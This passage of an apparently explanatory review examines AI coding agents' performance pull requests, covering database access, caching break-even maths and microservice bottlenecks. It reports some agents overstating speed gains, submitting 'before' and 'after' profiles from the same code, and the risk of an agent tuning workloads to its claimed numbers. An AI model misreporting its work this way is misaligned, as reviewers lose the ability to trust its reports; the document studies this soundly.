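The few reviewers who questioned the benefit exposed weaknesses in the claims. When one asked Copilot what its change to a graphics add-on for the game Skyrim would save, it replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described", and the PR was closed four hours after it opened. In Thoth, another project, Copilot postponed loading a large library until the program received its first "INIT" command. According to the description, start-up fell from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", so every session would still load the library,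 only slightly later. The reported figure may well have been right, but it covered only start-up and excluded the time spent loading the library afterward.

That exchange required knowing how people use the program. An agent could have reached the same answer by timing a whole session before it opened the PR.

Like performance tests, reported measurements made no visible difference to whether projects merged a fix. Rejected fixes reported a measurement slightly more often than merged ones, 20% against 15%, but the difference was no longer significant once Qi and colleagues compared fixes by the same agent. The type of optimisation mattered less than it had seemed to when Opu and colleagues compared acceptance rates across all agents together. The main exception in the hand-labelled fixes was postponed work of the kind in Thoth. Projects accepted 40% of those fixes, compared with 57% of all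 fixes that they had either merged or rejected.

The best predictor of acceptance was the share of earlier agent PRs that the project had merged. Projects that had merged at most 40% of them accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result for 40,214 PRs of all kinds from AIDev. The submitter's characteristics outweighed other factors for both humans and agents.

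Part of this pattern comes from people merging their own agents' work, which accounts for more than 80% of the merged fixes from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. Of 306 such merges, 209 happened within an hour, almost always without a written comment. These people presumably looked at the code, but an hour leaves little time for a careful benchmark, and the PRs show no sign of one.

Two PRs in crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, contained the same fix, but only the second was merged. Devin opened the first, proposing to delete two lines that, according to its description, put duplicate results into the text sent to a language model. A maintainer's account posted an automated review, but nobody approved the PR, and Devin closed it eight days later for inactivity. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the PR within seven minutes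 and the developer merged it seven minutes later, so the code was evidently not what kept Devin's PR from being merged.

In projects that decide case by case, the content of a fix does seem to matter. Fixes that replaced or removed code were more likely to be merged than fixes that mostly added it. Qi and colleagues also gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected PR by the same agent in the same repository, and asked which it would merge. It picked the merged one in 33 pairs, often because the rejected one added more machinery. The model may have seen some of these PRs in training, so the result is suggestive at best. If it is right, maintainers are judging how much code they will have to look after, which, unlike speed, they can see by reading the fix.

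Peng and colleagues argue that agents should aim higher than current human practice and make rigorous measurement routine. Time and computing resources are not the main barrier for fixes like these. Qi and colleagues' simpler protocol used one container and at most 30 minutes per fix, and it exposed an 80-fold slowdown in a PR described as saving time.

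## Database and file access: changes that add work

Moving a single step of a query caused the 80-fold slowdown in opteryx, a query engine. Programs that use databases and files often spend more time waiting for data than computing with it. Their speed then depends mainly on how often they request data and how much they get back, and a change that looks like an improvement in the source code can increase either.

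### How data access becomes slow

To show a web page of 100 orders with each customer's name, a program might send one query for the orders and then, in a loop, one query per order for the customer. Programmers call this the N+1 pattern, because N rows require N queries on top of the first one. If each query takes 2 ms, mostly for the round trip to the database server, the 101 queries take 202 ms. Fetching the orders with one query and all their customers with another takes 4 ms.

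The loop is easy to miss when reading code. Many programs use an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that presents database rows as objects and sends the queries itself. Code that reads the customer's name from an order may use a value already in memory or send a new query, depending on settings elsewhere in the project. *Analyzing the Adoption of Database Management Systems* (2026) describes how developers avoid the problem by bypassing the ORM and writing queries by hand in SQL, the standard language for relational databases.

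A small benchmark can also miss the loop. With three orders and a local database that answers each query in 0.05 ms, the loop takes 0.2 ms and the better version takes 0.1 ms. Counting queries is more reliable here than timing them, since the loop sends four queries for three orders and the better version still sends two.

Combining queries to save round trips can also add work. Suppose each of the 100 orders has 20 items and 10 comments. Three separate queries return 100 orders, 2,000 items and 1,000 comments, or 3,100 rows. A single query that joins all three tables returns 20,000 rows, because it pairs every item with every comment on the same order. It saves 4 ms by avoiding two round trips, but sending the extra rows may take longer than that.

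A missing index slows down individual queries. An index is a sorted structure that maps a value, such as a customer number, to the rows that contain it. Without one, the database must read the whole table to find a customer's orders. If each block of the index points to 100 others, the database can find one entry among a million in three steps. But it must also update every index whenever it adds a row. And for a query that needs half the table, jumping from the index to each row can take longer than reading the table straight through.

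A database can run a query in several ways, each a sequence of steps called a query plan. The query optimizer chooses a plan by estimating how much work each one would take, without running them.

The third common fault is fetching rows and then discarding them. A program may load a whole table to count its rows, or split a long list into pages in a way that gets slower with every page. With 100 rows per page, a SQL query for page 100 can skip 9,900 rows and return the next 100, but the database typically still has to step through the skipped rows. Reading all 100 pages this way means stepping through 505,000 rows to deliver 10,000. A program can avoid this by saving its place at the last row of each page and requesting the rows after it, provided there is an index in the right order.

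### Looking for the stated reason

In a PR, an agent usually names a mechanism like these, such as fewer queries or a file read only once. Sehgal and colleagues checked whether the mechanism was present as well as whether the code got faster. To check the mechanism, they used system calls, the requests a program must make to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or send data over a network. A tracing tool can record every such call. If a PR replaces 2,000 reads of a file with one, the trace of head should contain far fewer read calls than the trace of base.

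They started from 1,343 performance PRs that changed Python code, taken from the fifth version of AIDev. A language model extracted the mechanisms each PR claimed, and 14% of the PRs named none. Before measuring anything, the researchers decided which signals in the kernel or the processor had to change if a claim was true. These are the ones most relevant to data access:

| Claimed mechanism | Share of PRs | Expected signal in head |
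|---|---|---|
| Lazy loading | 4.1% | Fewer files opened or fewer bytes read |
| Reused connections or other resources | 3.9% | Fewer new connections, threads or processes |
| Faster database queries | 3.7% | Fewer reads of database pages |
| Fewer database queries | 3.6% | Fewer round trips |
| No repeated file access | 2.6% | Fewer files opened, fewer reads or fewer bytes |

A build agent based on Claude Code then prepared each PR for measurement and wrote a workload that ran the changed code. It saw the code and the changes but not the PR's title, description or commit messages, and the researchers blocked its access to the project's history. This avoids a weakness in Qi and colleagues' re-run of rejected fixes, where the agent writing the workload knew the claimed numbers and could have chosen inputs to suit them. But an agent that doesn't know the claim may write a workload that runs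 a different part of a large PR from the one the claim is about. The researchers found three such cases by hand and removed them.

A separate program checked every workload. To pass, a workload had to run on both versions without network access, take between 0.5 and 30 seconds on the base version, and execute at least 80% of the changed lines, or 50% in large PRs. Of the first 150 PRs, 91 got a workload that passed, at a cost of about $0.37 per PR. Of the rest, 13 needed an external service, and 14 only added new code, so there was nothing in the base version to compare against.

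In each round of measurement, the researchers ran base, head and base again. They timed each ten times without the tracer, which would have slowed the runs, and ran each five times with it. A PR counted as faster only if the median time fell by at least 5% and every run of head was faster than every run of base. A signal had to change by at least 10% in the claimed direction, again with no overlap between the head and base runs. When the researchers applied this rule to the two sets of base runs, none of the 1,796 tests showed a change.

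After exclusions, 82 PRs remained:

| | Faster | No clear change | Slower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected signal present | 28 | 3 | 3 | 34 |
| Expected signal absent | 4 | 25 | 19 | 48 |
| Total | 32 | 28 | 22 | 82 |

PRs that made the code faster usually had the signal for their stated reason. The six PRs that had the signal but did not make the code faster probably improved something that was not the bottleneck. Most of the slower PRs had no signal, so the agent's reason was wrong regardless of speed.

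The match in 28 of the 32 faster PRs is weaker evidence than it appears. For many mechanisms, a drop in the number of processor instructions was enough to count as a match, and almost anything that speeds up a program has that effect. Among the faster PRs, the instruction count fell for 88% of the mechanisms they claimed and 77% of those they did not. System calls and other kernel signals better distinguished claimed mechanisms from unclaimed ones (49% against 29%), but only 14 of the 28 PRs showed a kernel signal for their claim.

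A useful change can also show no signal. A cache, for example, helps only when the program requests the same thing more than once, so a workload that never repeats a request will not show the benefit. In addition, 42 of the 82 PRs changed the program's output, so base and head were not always doing the same work. These are early results from a planned 949 PRs, and up to 15 of the 82 came from one repository.

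Of the 14 PRs whose authors cited a benchmark, 8 sped up the blind agent's workload, compared with 12 of the 38 whose authors relied on reasoning alone. This suggests that measuring may help, but the groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

### Four changes and their system calls

Two instructive cases come from iPhotron, a photo manager. In PR 453, Copilot tried to remove the slowdown on late pages of a database listing and to load photos on demand instead of all at once. On the test workload, the time fell from 2.60 to 2.28 seconds, a speed-up ratio of 1.14. Anyone who only timed the change would have accepted Copilot's explanation for the gain as well as the gain itself.

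In the trace, system calls rose 3.49-fold, from 74,797 to 261,258. Calls that read from a given position in a file rose 11.56-fold, and the program read 2.47 times as many bytes. It used 32 threads instead of 19 and 1.32 times as much processor time. Its peak memory, which loading on demand might have reduced, stayed the same.

Since processor time went up while elapsed time went down, head must have spent less time waiting or done more of its work in parallel. That is a real benefit on an idle machine with fast storage, but the additional reads could cancel it on a slow disk or a laptop busy with other programs. The measured gain may therefore not hold on other machines, and the PR's description would not lead a reviewer to test for this.

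PR 564, by Jules, was meant to save time by reusing existing thumbnails. Head took 10.19 seconds on a workload that base finished in 0.90, or 11.35 times as long. The likely cause is the number of calls to list a directory's contents, which rose from 294 in base to 12,294 in head.

The blind agent had put 500 unrelated files in the thumbnail folder. Listing a folder of that size commonly takes two calls, one to get the names and one to confirm that none are left. If it did here, head listed the folder 6,000 more times than base and went through three million file names. This is the N+1 pattern with files in place of rows, and a larger photo library can make it worse by increasing both the number of listings and the number of names in each.

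An agent that tried the new code on a folder with only a handful of photos might have seen the thumbnails appear promptly and had no reason to look for a slowdown. The two versions also produced different output, so some of the extra time may have gone into work that the base version did not do. The nearly 42-fold rise in directory listings would still need an explanation.

The third case concerns network connections. Opening a connection takes at least one round trip before any data can flow, and encryption adds to that, so programs that send many requests keep a pool of open connections and reuse them. In PR 16 of gemini-notebook-mcp-cli, Claude Code promised such a pool for web requests, along with non-blocking input and output, which lets a program do other work while it waits for a reply.

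The change did add non-blocking behavior, and the main thread spent 13% less time off the processor. But it did not pool connections, as the code opened four connections to a local stand-in for the web service both before and after the change. The changed code also made 2.16 times as many system calls, including 2.86 times as many of the calls that threads use to wait for and wake one another. Run time rose from 4.32 to 6.32 seconds, a speed-up ratio of 0.68.

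That ratio was measured against a stand-in that ran on the same machine and replied without network delay, so non-blocking code had little waiting time to use for other work. With a distant server, the loss might shrink or even become a gain. The missing pool is still a fault in the PR and not in the test, because a working pool would have reduced connections to the stand-in just as it would to a real server. Counting connections before and after the change would have revealed the fault without any timing.

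The change that worked was in mlflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects. In PR 19520, Copilot made the program transfer stored files by streaming them in chunks. Read calls fell from 17,215 to 4,063 while the number of bytes stayed the same, so each call fetched about four times as much. Instructions fell by 27% and elapsed time by 18%, a speed-up ratio of 1.22. The system calls and the timing are both consistent with the reason for the change, and the equal byte count shows that the program didn't get faster by reading less of the file.

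### A limit in the wrong place

The fault in the opteryx PR was in the query plan. A query with a LIMIT of 10 returns at most ten rows, and the engine can save work by applying that limit early, so that later steps have fewer rows to process. This technique is called limit pushdown, and InfluxData's *Optimizing SQL (and DataFrames) in DataFusion* explains it for another query engine.

In a simple plan, a scan reads rows from the table, a projection selects or computes the query's output columns, and the limit caps the number of rows returned. Engineers draw such plans with the scan at the bottom and the result at the top, so "down" means earlier. Moving the limit below the projection is safe because a projection changes the columns but not the number of rows. The engine then computes columns for only ten rows.

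Applying a query's limit before its filter is usually wrong. If a query asks for ten orders from June, taking the first ten orders and then keeping those from June may leave none. *Turning LIMIT into an I/O Optimization* (Wang, 2026) describes an exception that DataFusion uses. The engine looks for blocks whose rows are all certain to pass the filter. If the earliest date in a block is 3 June and the latest is 20 June, every row in it passes, and if the block has at least ten rows, the engine can answer the query without reading other blocks.

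The opteryx change was supposed to be a limit pushdown, but according to Qi and colleagues it moved the limit above the projection, so the projection had to process rows that the limit would then discard. With a limit of 10 on a 1,000-row table, that can mean computing columns for 1,000 rows instead of 10. The measured slowdown of 80 times on a 1,000-row query is similar in size to this hundredfold increase, although the exact figure depends on the limit and on how long the columns take to compute.

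Both plans return valid results, so a functional test would pass. On a table with ten rows, they would do the same amount of work. A test that counted the rows entering the projection would have caught the mistake.

### Queries and indexes on real databases

None of these measurements shows how agents' changes affect a live database server. The database stand-in in Sehgal and colleagues' study can reveal how many queries a program sends, but it does not search tables, so neither a missing index nor a new one affects measured performance. The re-runs by Qi and colleagues also left out fixes that needed a live database.

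Of the 1,262 fixes that Qi and colleagues classified, 6% relied mainly on batching and another 5% on tuning queries or input and output. Many of these fixes probably don't involve a database server, but a small test program is least informative for those that do. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave a language model a query and timed its answer on a real database.

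A rewritten query should return the same rows, but it can run more slowly. *ReSequel* (2026) compared query-rewriting systems on PostgreSQL, MySQL and DuckDB, and found that most of the Join Order Benchmark queries that Gemini rewrote became slower. Other systems based on language models improved only a few queries and often slowed others down. PostgreSQL already ran most of these queries well, so a rewrite could gain little and could easily lead to a worse plan. The exceptions included a group of queries with redundant joins, which had 14 joins over ten tables.

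ReSequel, the system the paper proposes, uses smaller samples of the database to help select among rewrites. Its overall speed-up over PostgreSQL on that benchmark was 1.14. It did less well on a 386 GB data set that was hard to sample. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from the selection step, and that this step depends on the quality of the samples.

Benchmarks for models tend to make the task easier than it is in a real repository. In *ProcArena*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test models on procedures that run inside PostgreSQL and Oracle databases. For the optimisation tasks, they deliberately slow down a working procedure without changing what it does. The model must then speed it up in a single submission, without running anything first. A large improvement is therefore always available, and the task implies that there is something to fix. An agent looking through a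 mature project has no such assurance, and may do best to change nothing.

The most detailed evidence concerns indexes. In *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 105 queries from four companies' databases and 22 from the standard TPC-H benchmark. They gave GPT-5, a model from 2025, each query with its table definitions, existing indexes and current plan, and asked which indexes to add. They repeated the request five times per query, built every recommended set of indexes and took the median of five timed runs.

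They compared GPT-5 with Microsoft's own Database Tuning Advisor, which uses the query optimizer to estimate how much work a query would take if certain indexes existed. For about two thirds of the queries, the best of GPT-5's five answers was at least comparable to the advisor's. For 31% of them, it was at least 20% faster.

The advisor lost mostly where the optimizer's estimates were wrong. One company's query took about 10 seconds before tuning. The advisor chose indexes with an estimated cost of 34, and the query then took 111 seconds. GPT-5's best set had a higher estimated cost, 41, but cut the time to 4.3 seconds. So a mature tool that relies on estimates can also cause a tenfold regression, and anyone comparing estimated costs would have chosen the slower set.

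But those are the best of GPT-5's five answers for each query, and finding the best one requires building the indexes and timing the query. The worst of the five did not beat the advisor on any TPC-H query. On one company's database, the worst answer did not improve most queries and made some exceed the five-minute time limit. The model, prompt and query were the same each time, so an agent that submits its first answer without measuring it is in effect choosing one of the five at random.

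Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to explain its choices and found that it followed a few simple rules: find the scans in the plan that required the most work, order an index's columns to match the query's filters and joins, include every column the query needed, and ignore small tables. The researchers wrote these rules into a program that gives the same answer every time. On queries where GPT-5 had beaten the advisor, the program achieved most of GPT-5's gains.

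Skipping tables that account for 1% or less of the estimated cost is sensible but proved unreliable. Two queries took close to five minutes or longer with either GPT-5's indexes or the advisor's. The program cut them to about ten seconds when it built indexes for every table, but lost nearly all of that improvement when it followed the rule.

The experiment timed only queries, so it doesn't measure the extra work the new indexes create when the database adds or changes rows. It also tested most queries one at a time. When choosing indexes for a whole set of queries, the advisor was more consistent than GPT-5, although GPT-5 did significantly better on two of the five sets. Poor recommendations became more common as the sets grew.

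Measuring a database change is harder than measuring a function that runs in a container. Building an index on a large table takes time and can disrupt a database in use, and the result depends on data that the code repository does not contain. Wang and colleagues suggest testing indexes on a branch, which is a copy of the database that the system can create without duplicating all the data. Without something like this, an agent can read a query and its plan but cannot measure which of its proposed changes is slow.

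## Caching: when a stored result costs more than it saves

A cache takes some work to maintain and is meant to save more work later. Caching was the main change in 20% of the 1,262 agent-written performance fixes that Qi and colleagues classified, twice the share of the next most common remedy. When the fault was repeated computation, agents added a cache in 67% of cases. Codex and Devin relied on caching in 26% of their fixes and Copilot in 14%.

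An agent can often spot repeated work by reading the code. Whether caching that work saves time depends on how often real requests repeat and how long each step takes, and the code rarely shows either.

### Keys, stale data and memory

A cache stores each result under a key, such as a file name or a customer number. A request is a hit if its key is already in the cache and a miss otherwise. The hit rate is the share of requests that are hits.

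The choice of key affects the hit rate. The online shop program nuxtcommerce cached each product response under the request's full URL. Codex proposed caching the product data under the product's name or stock number instead. URLs that differ only in an advertising tag would then share one entry, which could raise the hit rate. The size of the increase would depend on which URLs customers use. The owner closed the PR after four days without a comment.

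Stored results can also go stale, meaning the original has changed but the cache still returns the old answer. A program can let entries expire after a fixed time, or delete an entry whenever the original changes. Deleting entries is more precise, but the programmer has to find every place where the original can change.

How much harm stale data does depends on the data. In Cal.com, Devin cached two lookups on the page where people set their available hours, and kept the results for an hour. Unless the program also cleared the cache after every edit, someone who changed their hours could keep seeing the old ones. In the music app Echo, Copilot proposed showing stored lyrics immediately and loading fresh ones in the background. Lyrics rarely change, so an old copy does little harm. But the app would still load the lyrics every time, so the change would shorten the wait without reducing network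 traffic. Neither project merged its PR.

Third, a cache uses memory. A hundred thousand results of 2 kilobytes each take up 200 megabytes. Most caches therefore have a size limit and evict (delete) old entries to make room for new ones. Eviction is safe only if the program can recompute the deleted result. A merged fix in AGI-Alpha-Agent-v0 changed a rate limiter, which counts each client's requests and blocks clients that send too many. Qi and colleagues found that the new version let a blocked client through when more than 1,024 clients were active. This would happen if the limiter had started to evict its counts, because it would treat a client with no count as new.

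### The break-even hit rate

Let c be the cost of computing a result, l the cost of looking in the cache, and s the cost of storing a new entry. Without a cache, every request costs c. With one, every request costs l, and a miss costs a further c + s. If h is the hit rate, the average cost per request is:

**l + (1 − h)(c + s)**

The cache pays if this is less than c. Subtracting l from both sides and dividing by c + s gives 1 − h < (c − l)/(c + s), which rearranges to:

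**h > (l + s)/(c + s)**

Suppose that computing a result takes 50 microseconds, a lookup takes 5 and storing takes 10. To save time, the cache needs a hit rate above 15/60, or 25%. If computing the result takes only 4 microseconds, the required rate is 15/14, or 107%, which is impossible. Even a hit is slower than having no cache, because the lookup takes 5 microseconds and avoids only 4 microseconds of work.

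| Hit rate | Speed-up ratio if c = 50 | Speed-up ratio if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 1.43 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 10 | 0.80 |

The bottom row shows the cache's maximum benefit. At a hit rate of 100% the ratio is c/l, so caching a result that was already quick to compute saves little.

A simple benchmark tends to exaggerate the benefit of caching. If it sends the same request 1,000 times, 999 of them are hits, and the cache in the first example makes the program 9.9 times as fast. But if only 20% of requests in real use are hits, the same cache makes the program 6% slower.

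A cache with a size limit can abruptly stop helping and start slowing a program down when the data outgrows it. Suppose that a program repeatedly reads 1,000 records in order, and its cache holds 900 and evicts whichever entry has gone unused the longest. Each record is then evicted shortly before the program needs it again, so the hit rate is zero. With 900 records or fewer, every request after the first pass is a hit. An agent that tested this cache on 500 records would measure a large speed-up and miss the slowdown at 1,000.

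Before writing a cache, a developer or agent can roughly check whether it would help by recording the keys the function would use during a realistic run, then counting the requests n and the distinct keys d. The first request for each key has to miss, so an initially empty cache can't have a hit rate above 1 − d/n. If 10,000 requests include 9,000 distinct keys, the limit is 10%, and a cache that needs a 25% hit rate to break even isn't worth building.

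### A measured slowdown in Blender

The clearest failure is the 57-fold slowdown in the Blender add-on, which came from a cache of parent-child relationships and appeared on a benchmark with many springs. Under the break-even formula, a request to a cache takes at most c + l + s, so if that is 57 times c, the lookup and storage together must take at least 56 times as long as the work they were meant to save. A poor hit rate alone could not have caused this, because if the lookup and storage took no longer than the original work, even a cache with no hits would at most double the running time.

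Finding an object's parent is often fast, because many programs keep a direct reference to it. A cache that rebuilt its table of relationships at every request, or checked the whole table for changes, could easily take 56 times as long. In either case, the slowdown would get worse as the number of springs grew.

The PR included "before" and "after" profiles, but Qi and colleagues found that both came from the same branch, so the comparison measured the same version of the code twice.

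This is an easy mistake to make with add-ons. The host program may load an installed copy from its own folder, so switching branches in the repository does not necessarily change the code that runs. An agent can guard against this by having the program print the ID of the loaded commit at the start of each run. With that line in both profiles, a reviewer could have seen that they came from the same code.

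### A cache that never hits

PR 4118, by Codex, added a cache to wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio on web pages, but the cache did nothing because one line was missing. The library can draw a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. To draw one, it analyses many short slices of the recording. Zooming in changes the picture but not the frequencies, so the PR stored the frequencies for reuse.

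Before reusing the stored results, the new code checks that they belong to the current recording. It does this by comparing the current audio with a field meant to hold the audio from the previous analysis. But according to Qi and colleagues, the change never assigns a value to that field, so the comparison always fails and the library analyses the decoded audio again each time it draws.

The hit rate in the formula is zero, so the cache provides no gain. Its lookup is a single comparison, which probably slows the code too little to measure. These conclusions come from reading the code rather than timing it.

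The picture is correct whether or not the cache works, so a test of the output would pass. Timing a single drawing would not reveal the problem either, because the first drawing requires the full analysis even when the cache works. A useful test would draw the spectrogram, zoom in, and check that the library had analysed the audio only once. The project's owner opened the 19-line PR using Codex and merged it four minutes later without a review or comment.

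### Fifty calls per frame

Copilot's PR 1281 in skyrim-community-shaders, a graphics add-on for Skyrim, has a different weakness. The code had used function calls to find data in the game's renderer, which draws the picture. Copilot changed it to look up the data's locations once at start-up and store them, and edited eight other files to use those stored locations. The PR added 123 lines and deleted 40.

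Within an hour, a reviewer asked Copilot to analyse "what we're saving with this caching approach in real world terms". Copilot replied that the gains were much smaller than first described. The reviewer then asked the repository's owner, "did you have any evidence this was a hot path?" A hot path is code that runs often enough to account for a noticeable share of the running time.

The PR's claimed saving was more than 50 calls per frame. At 60 frames per second, the program has about 16.7 milliseconds for each frame. If each call took 20 nanoseconds, 50 calls would take one microsecond, or 0.006% of that time. The actual time per call may be several times higher or lower, but a player would still not notice the saving.

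This case counts as a gain smaller than claimed, but only because the agent conceded it. Nobody published a timing. The cache also created a risk of stale data. If the game moves or replaces the data, the stored location points to the wrong part of memory, and the program may crash. That concern comes from a language model's comparison of this PR with a merged one, and there is no report that it happened.

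The merged PR it was compared with, also by Copilot, saves work in the same project more simply. It added seven lines and deleted six so that the program updates the dragging of an on-screen overlay only while one is visible. Skipping unnecessary work needs no stored copy, so nothing can go stale. The PR was merged after 2.4 hours.

### A second cache beside the first

GitButler, a program for working with the version-control system Git, shows a card for each branch in its branch list. Each card made two calls to read the user's name and email address from Git's settings. With 50 branches, that is 100 calls for two values, and a cache could in principle answer 98 of those calls.

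In PR 10222, Copilot wrote a service that caches the settings for 30 seconds. Six of its 14 methods exist only so that it can be used in place of the original. The PR added 175 lines of production code and deleted 13. The maintainer closed it within 90 minutes, explaining that "the query system has caching built in" and might be able to hold these values while the page was open.

A redundant second cache can also return outdated answers for longer. If both caches keep entries for a fixed time, the outer one can store an answer just before it expires in the inner one and then keep it for its own full period, so the two delays add up. Copilot's service deleted an entry when the program changed a setting through it. But a user can also change their name with a Git command in a terminal, and the service would keep returning the old name until the 30 seconds were up.

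Copilot's test checked that two requests led to only one lookup, but it used a mock, a stand-in that returns a prepared answer immediately. Because a call to a mock takes almost no time, the test cannot measure how much time the service saves. It also does not measure the hit rate on a page full of cards.

That hit rate could be far below 98%. The cards may all appear at once and send their requests before the first answer arrives. If a cache stores only finished answers, all of those requests miss. A test that waits for the first answer before sending another request won't reveal the problem, but rendering a page with 50 branches and counting the calls to Git would. The count would also show whether the existing query system is enough.

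Nobody published a measurement of this PR, so it is evidence of duplicated machinery but not of a slowdown. Caches that fit into existing code can pass review much faster. In assistant-ui, a library for building chat interfaces, Devin wrapped five calculations in a built-in function of the React framework that keeps a result until its inputs change. The PR deleted nearly as many lines as it added, and the project merged it in 19 minutes without a human comment. The quick merge does not show that the calculations were slow enough to be worth caching.

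### The memory that goes unreported

A PR that adds a cache should report at least the time saved and the memory used. Peng and colleagues checked how often both appear in the 130 agent and human PRs in their dataset that added caching or buffering (holding data temporarily so that the program can handle it in larger batches) and included a benchmark or profile as evidence. Of these, 96 reported an improvement in running time, throughput, or data and network access.

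Only 29 of the 96 PRs also gave a figure for memory. Memory use rose in 17 of those (18% of all 96) and fell in 12. The share of PRs that reported higher memory use alongside the gain was almost the same for agents (10 of 55) and humans (7 of 41).

Some of the other PRs may have used little extra memory. But these PRs had the strongest kinds of evidence, and the text search found no memory figure in 67 of them. Agents do no worse than people here, which suggests that they follow the same convention of reporting only the improvement.

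Hit rates are probably even rarer. Peng and colleagues group them with other figures for data access and network traffic, and at most 5% of the performance PRs with evidence include any figure from that group. The share may be higher for caching PRs, since the 5% covers every kind of optimisation. Without a hit rate, a reviewer cannot use the break-even formula or judge whether the benchmark resembled real use.

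### When the cache is missing

Agents also leave out caches that a program needs. The best-known figures come from Codeflash, which sells code optimisation tools and so has a commercial interest in finding slow functions. *The Hidden Cost of Coding Agents* (Saurabh Misra, February 2026) describes the company's analysis of two PRs written entirely by Claude Code, one adding Java support in 52,000 lines and the other adding React support in 24,000. Codeflash found 118 functions with serious performance problems, which were between 3 and 446 times slower than they needed to be.

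*The Performance Blind Spot*, a later commentary on the analysis, groups the causes of the slowdowns into poor algorithms, redundant computation, missing caches and unsuitable data structures. In one of its examples, a function for finding helper functions was 74 times too slow because every call parsed the same source file again, turning its text into a structure that a program can work with. Another function was 16 times too slow because it repeatedly walked through such a structure without saving what it had found.

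By the break-even formula, a 74-fold gain from caching requires a hit rate (h) above 98.6%, because the speed-up could not exceed 1/(1 − h) even if lookups and storage took no time. That rate is realistic for a function that parses the file each time it runs. If it runs once for each of 200 functions in a file, 199 of the 200 parses are repeats, so a cache would have a hit rate of 99.5%. On a file with two functions, the same cache could at most double the speed.

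*The Performance Blind Spot* suggests that agents write each function in isolation, without considering that another part of the program will call it in a loop. This could explain both the useless caches and the missing ones, because the agent needed to know how often the function receives the same input, and that information lies outside the function.

The Codeflash figures compare each slow function with a faster version of the same function. These are not performance regressions in the usual sense, because the code was new and had no earlier version. The figures also don't measure how much slower the whole program was. Codeflash's 118 slow functions in 76,000 lines work out to about one per 640 lines, but there is no comparable count for code written by people.

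Asking a model to fix such functions does not reliably help. Codeflash reported in 2025, from an earlier analysis of 100,000 open-source functions, that 90% of the optimisations suggested by AI were incorrect or brought no measurable benefit. The models it tested are now old, and the company sells a tool that filters such suggestions.

Repeated work can also sometimes be avoided without a cache. The function that parsed the same file on every call could instead receive the parsed file from its caller. The program would then parse the file once, before the loop, with no lookups and no separate store to keep up to date. A cache makes more sense when the calls come from distant parts of the program that have no simple way to share a result.

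## Load on many services: correct changes that do not help

Agents often add useless caches because they don't know how the rest of a program calls a function. In a microservice system, the rest of the program is spread across other services, and the service that limits the speed can change with the number of users. When researchers tested agents on such systems in 2026, the most common failure was a correct change that didn't improve performance.

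### How a bottleneck moves

A microservice system splits an application into small programs, called services, that run separately and call one another over a network. An online shop might have one service for its catalogue, one for orders and one for payments. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *An Open-Source Benchmark Suite for Cloud and IoT Microservices*, built several such applications for research. One of them, a social network, has 36 different services and spends 36.3% of its execution time handling network traffic.

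Suppose every request passes through a front end that can handle 1,000 requests per second, an order service that can handle 400 and a database that can handle 500. The system can then handle 400 requests per second. Making the front end faster would not raise that limit. Doubling the order service's capacity to 800 would raise it only to 500, because the database would become the bottleneck. An agent that benchmarked the order service alone would measure a twofold gain, but the system could handle only 25% more requests.

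The same mistake can happen in a single program. According to Vercel's *Making Turborepo ninety six percent faster with agents sandboxes and humans*, an unattended agent working on the build tool Turborepo improved a microbenchmark by 97%, but improved performance in real use by only 0.02%. The agent could have run the changed tool on Turborepo's own source code, but never did.

Load also affects how long each request takes, because requests wait for one another. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, take varying amounts of time and go through one at a time. If S is the average time to handle a request and λ is the number that arrive per second, the average response time, including the wait, is:

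**S / (1 − λS)**

With S at 1 millisecond, a request takes 1.1 milliseconds on average when 100 arrive per second, and 10 milliseconds when 900 do. Halving S reduces these times to 0.53 and 0.91 milliseconds. The same code change therefore speeds up requests by a factor of about 2 under light load and 11 under heavy load. Amdahl's law does not account for this effect because the law holds the rest of the running time fixed.

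A profile taken under light load can therefore identify the wrong service as the bottleneck. Gan and colleagues found that the front end accounted for most of the social network's response time at low load, but that the databases and the services that manage them limited performance at high load.

A slowdown can also start in a service other than the busiest one. In another test, a web server fetched data from a cache over connections that could each carry only one request at a time. A slight delay in the cache made requests pile up at the web server, which then looked overloaded although the cache did not. Adding copies of the web server did not solve the problem and could make it worse by letting more traffic in.

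### Sixty-five tasks with a known cause

*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find the bottleneck in such a system. Its benchmark, MicroPerf-Bench, has 65 tasks in seven open-source microservice systems, three of which come from the collection by Gan and colleagues.

The researchers looked for real performance fixes in over 10,000 commits to 12 microservice projects, but found only 15 that they could separate from other changes. So they slowed the systems by adding known design faults, such as too many small calls between services. Before adding these faults, they repaired 15 existing defects so that the score would measure only recovery from the added ones. A single fault had to raise the average response time by at least 20%. There are 35 tasks with one fault and 30 with two or three.

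In a sample of 24 cases, experienced developers could not reliably tell these faults from real ones, identifying the source correctly 47.2% of the time. But a large improvement is always available, as in ProcArena's database tasks.

An agent may rewrite code and merge or split services. It may not add hardware, tune settings or switch off safeguards such as logging. After the agent finishes, the researchers rebuild the system, warm it up for 90 seconds and measure it three times under a fixed rate of mixed requests. Let L_D be the average response time (latency) of the slowed system, L_O that of the agent's version and L_R that of the reference system without the fault. The score is:

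**100 × (L_D − L_O) / (L_D − L_R), held between 0 and 100**

If the three latencies are 300, 270 and 200 milliseconds, the agent has recovered 30 of the 100 milliseconds lost and scores 30. If the agent's version takes 330 milliseconds, the formula gives −30, but the benchmark records 0, the same score as for a change with no effect. The score therefore does not show performance regressions. The paper does not count them separately either, and its category "no performance gain" includes both slowdowns and changes that made no difference.

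### What 1,755 runs achieved

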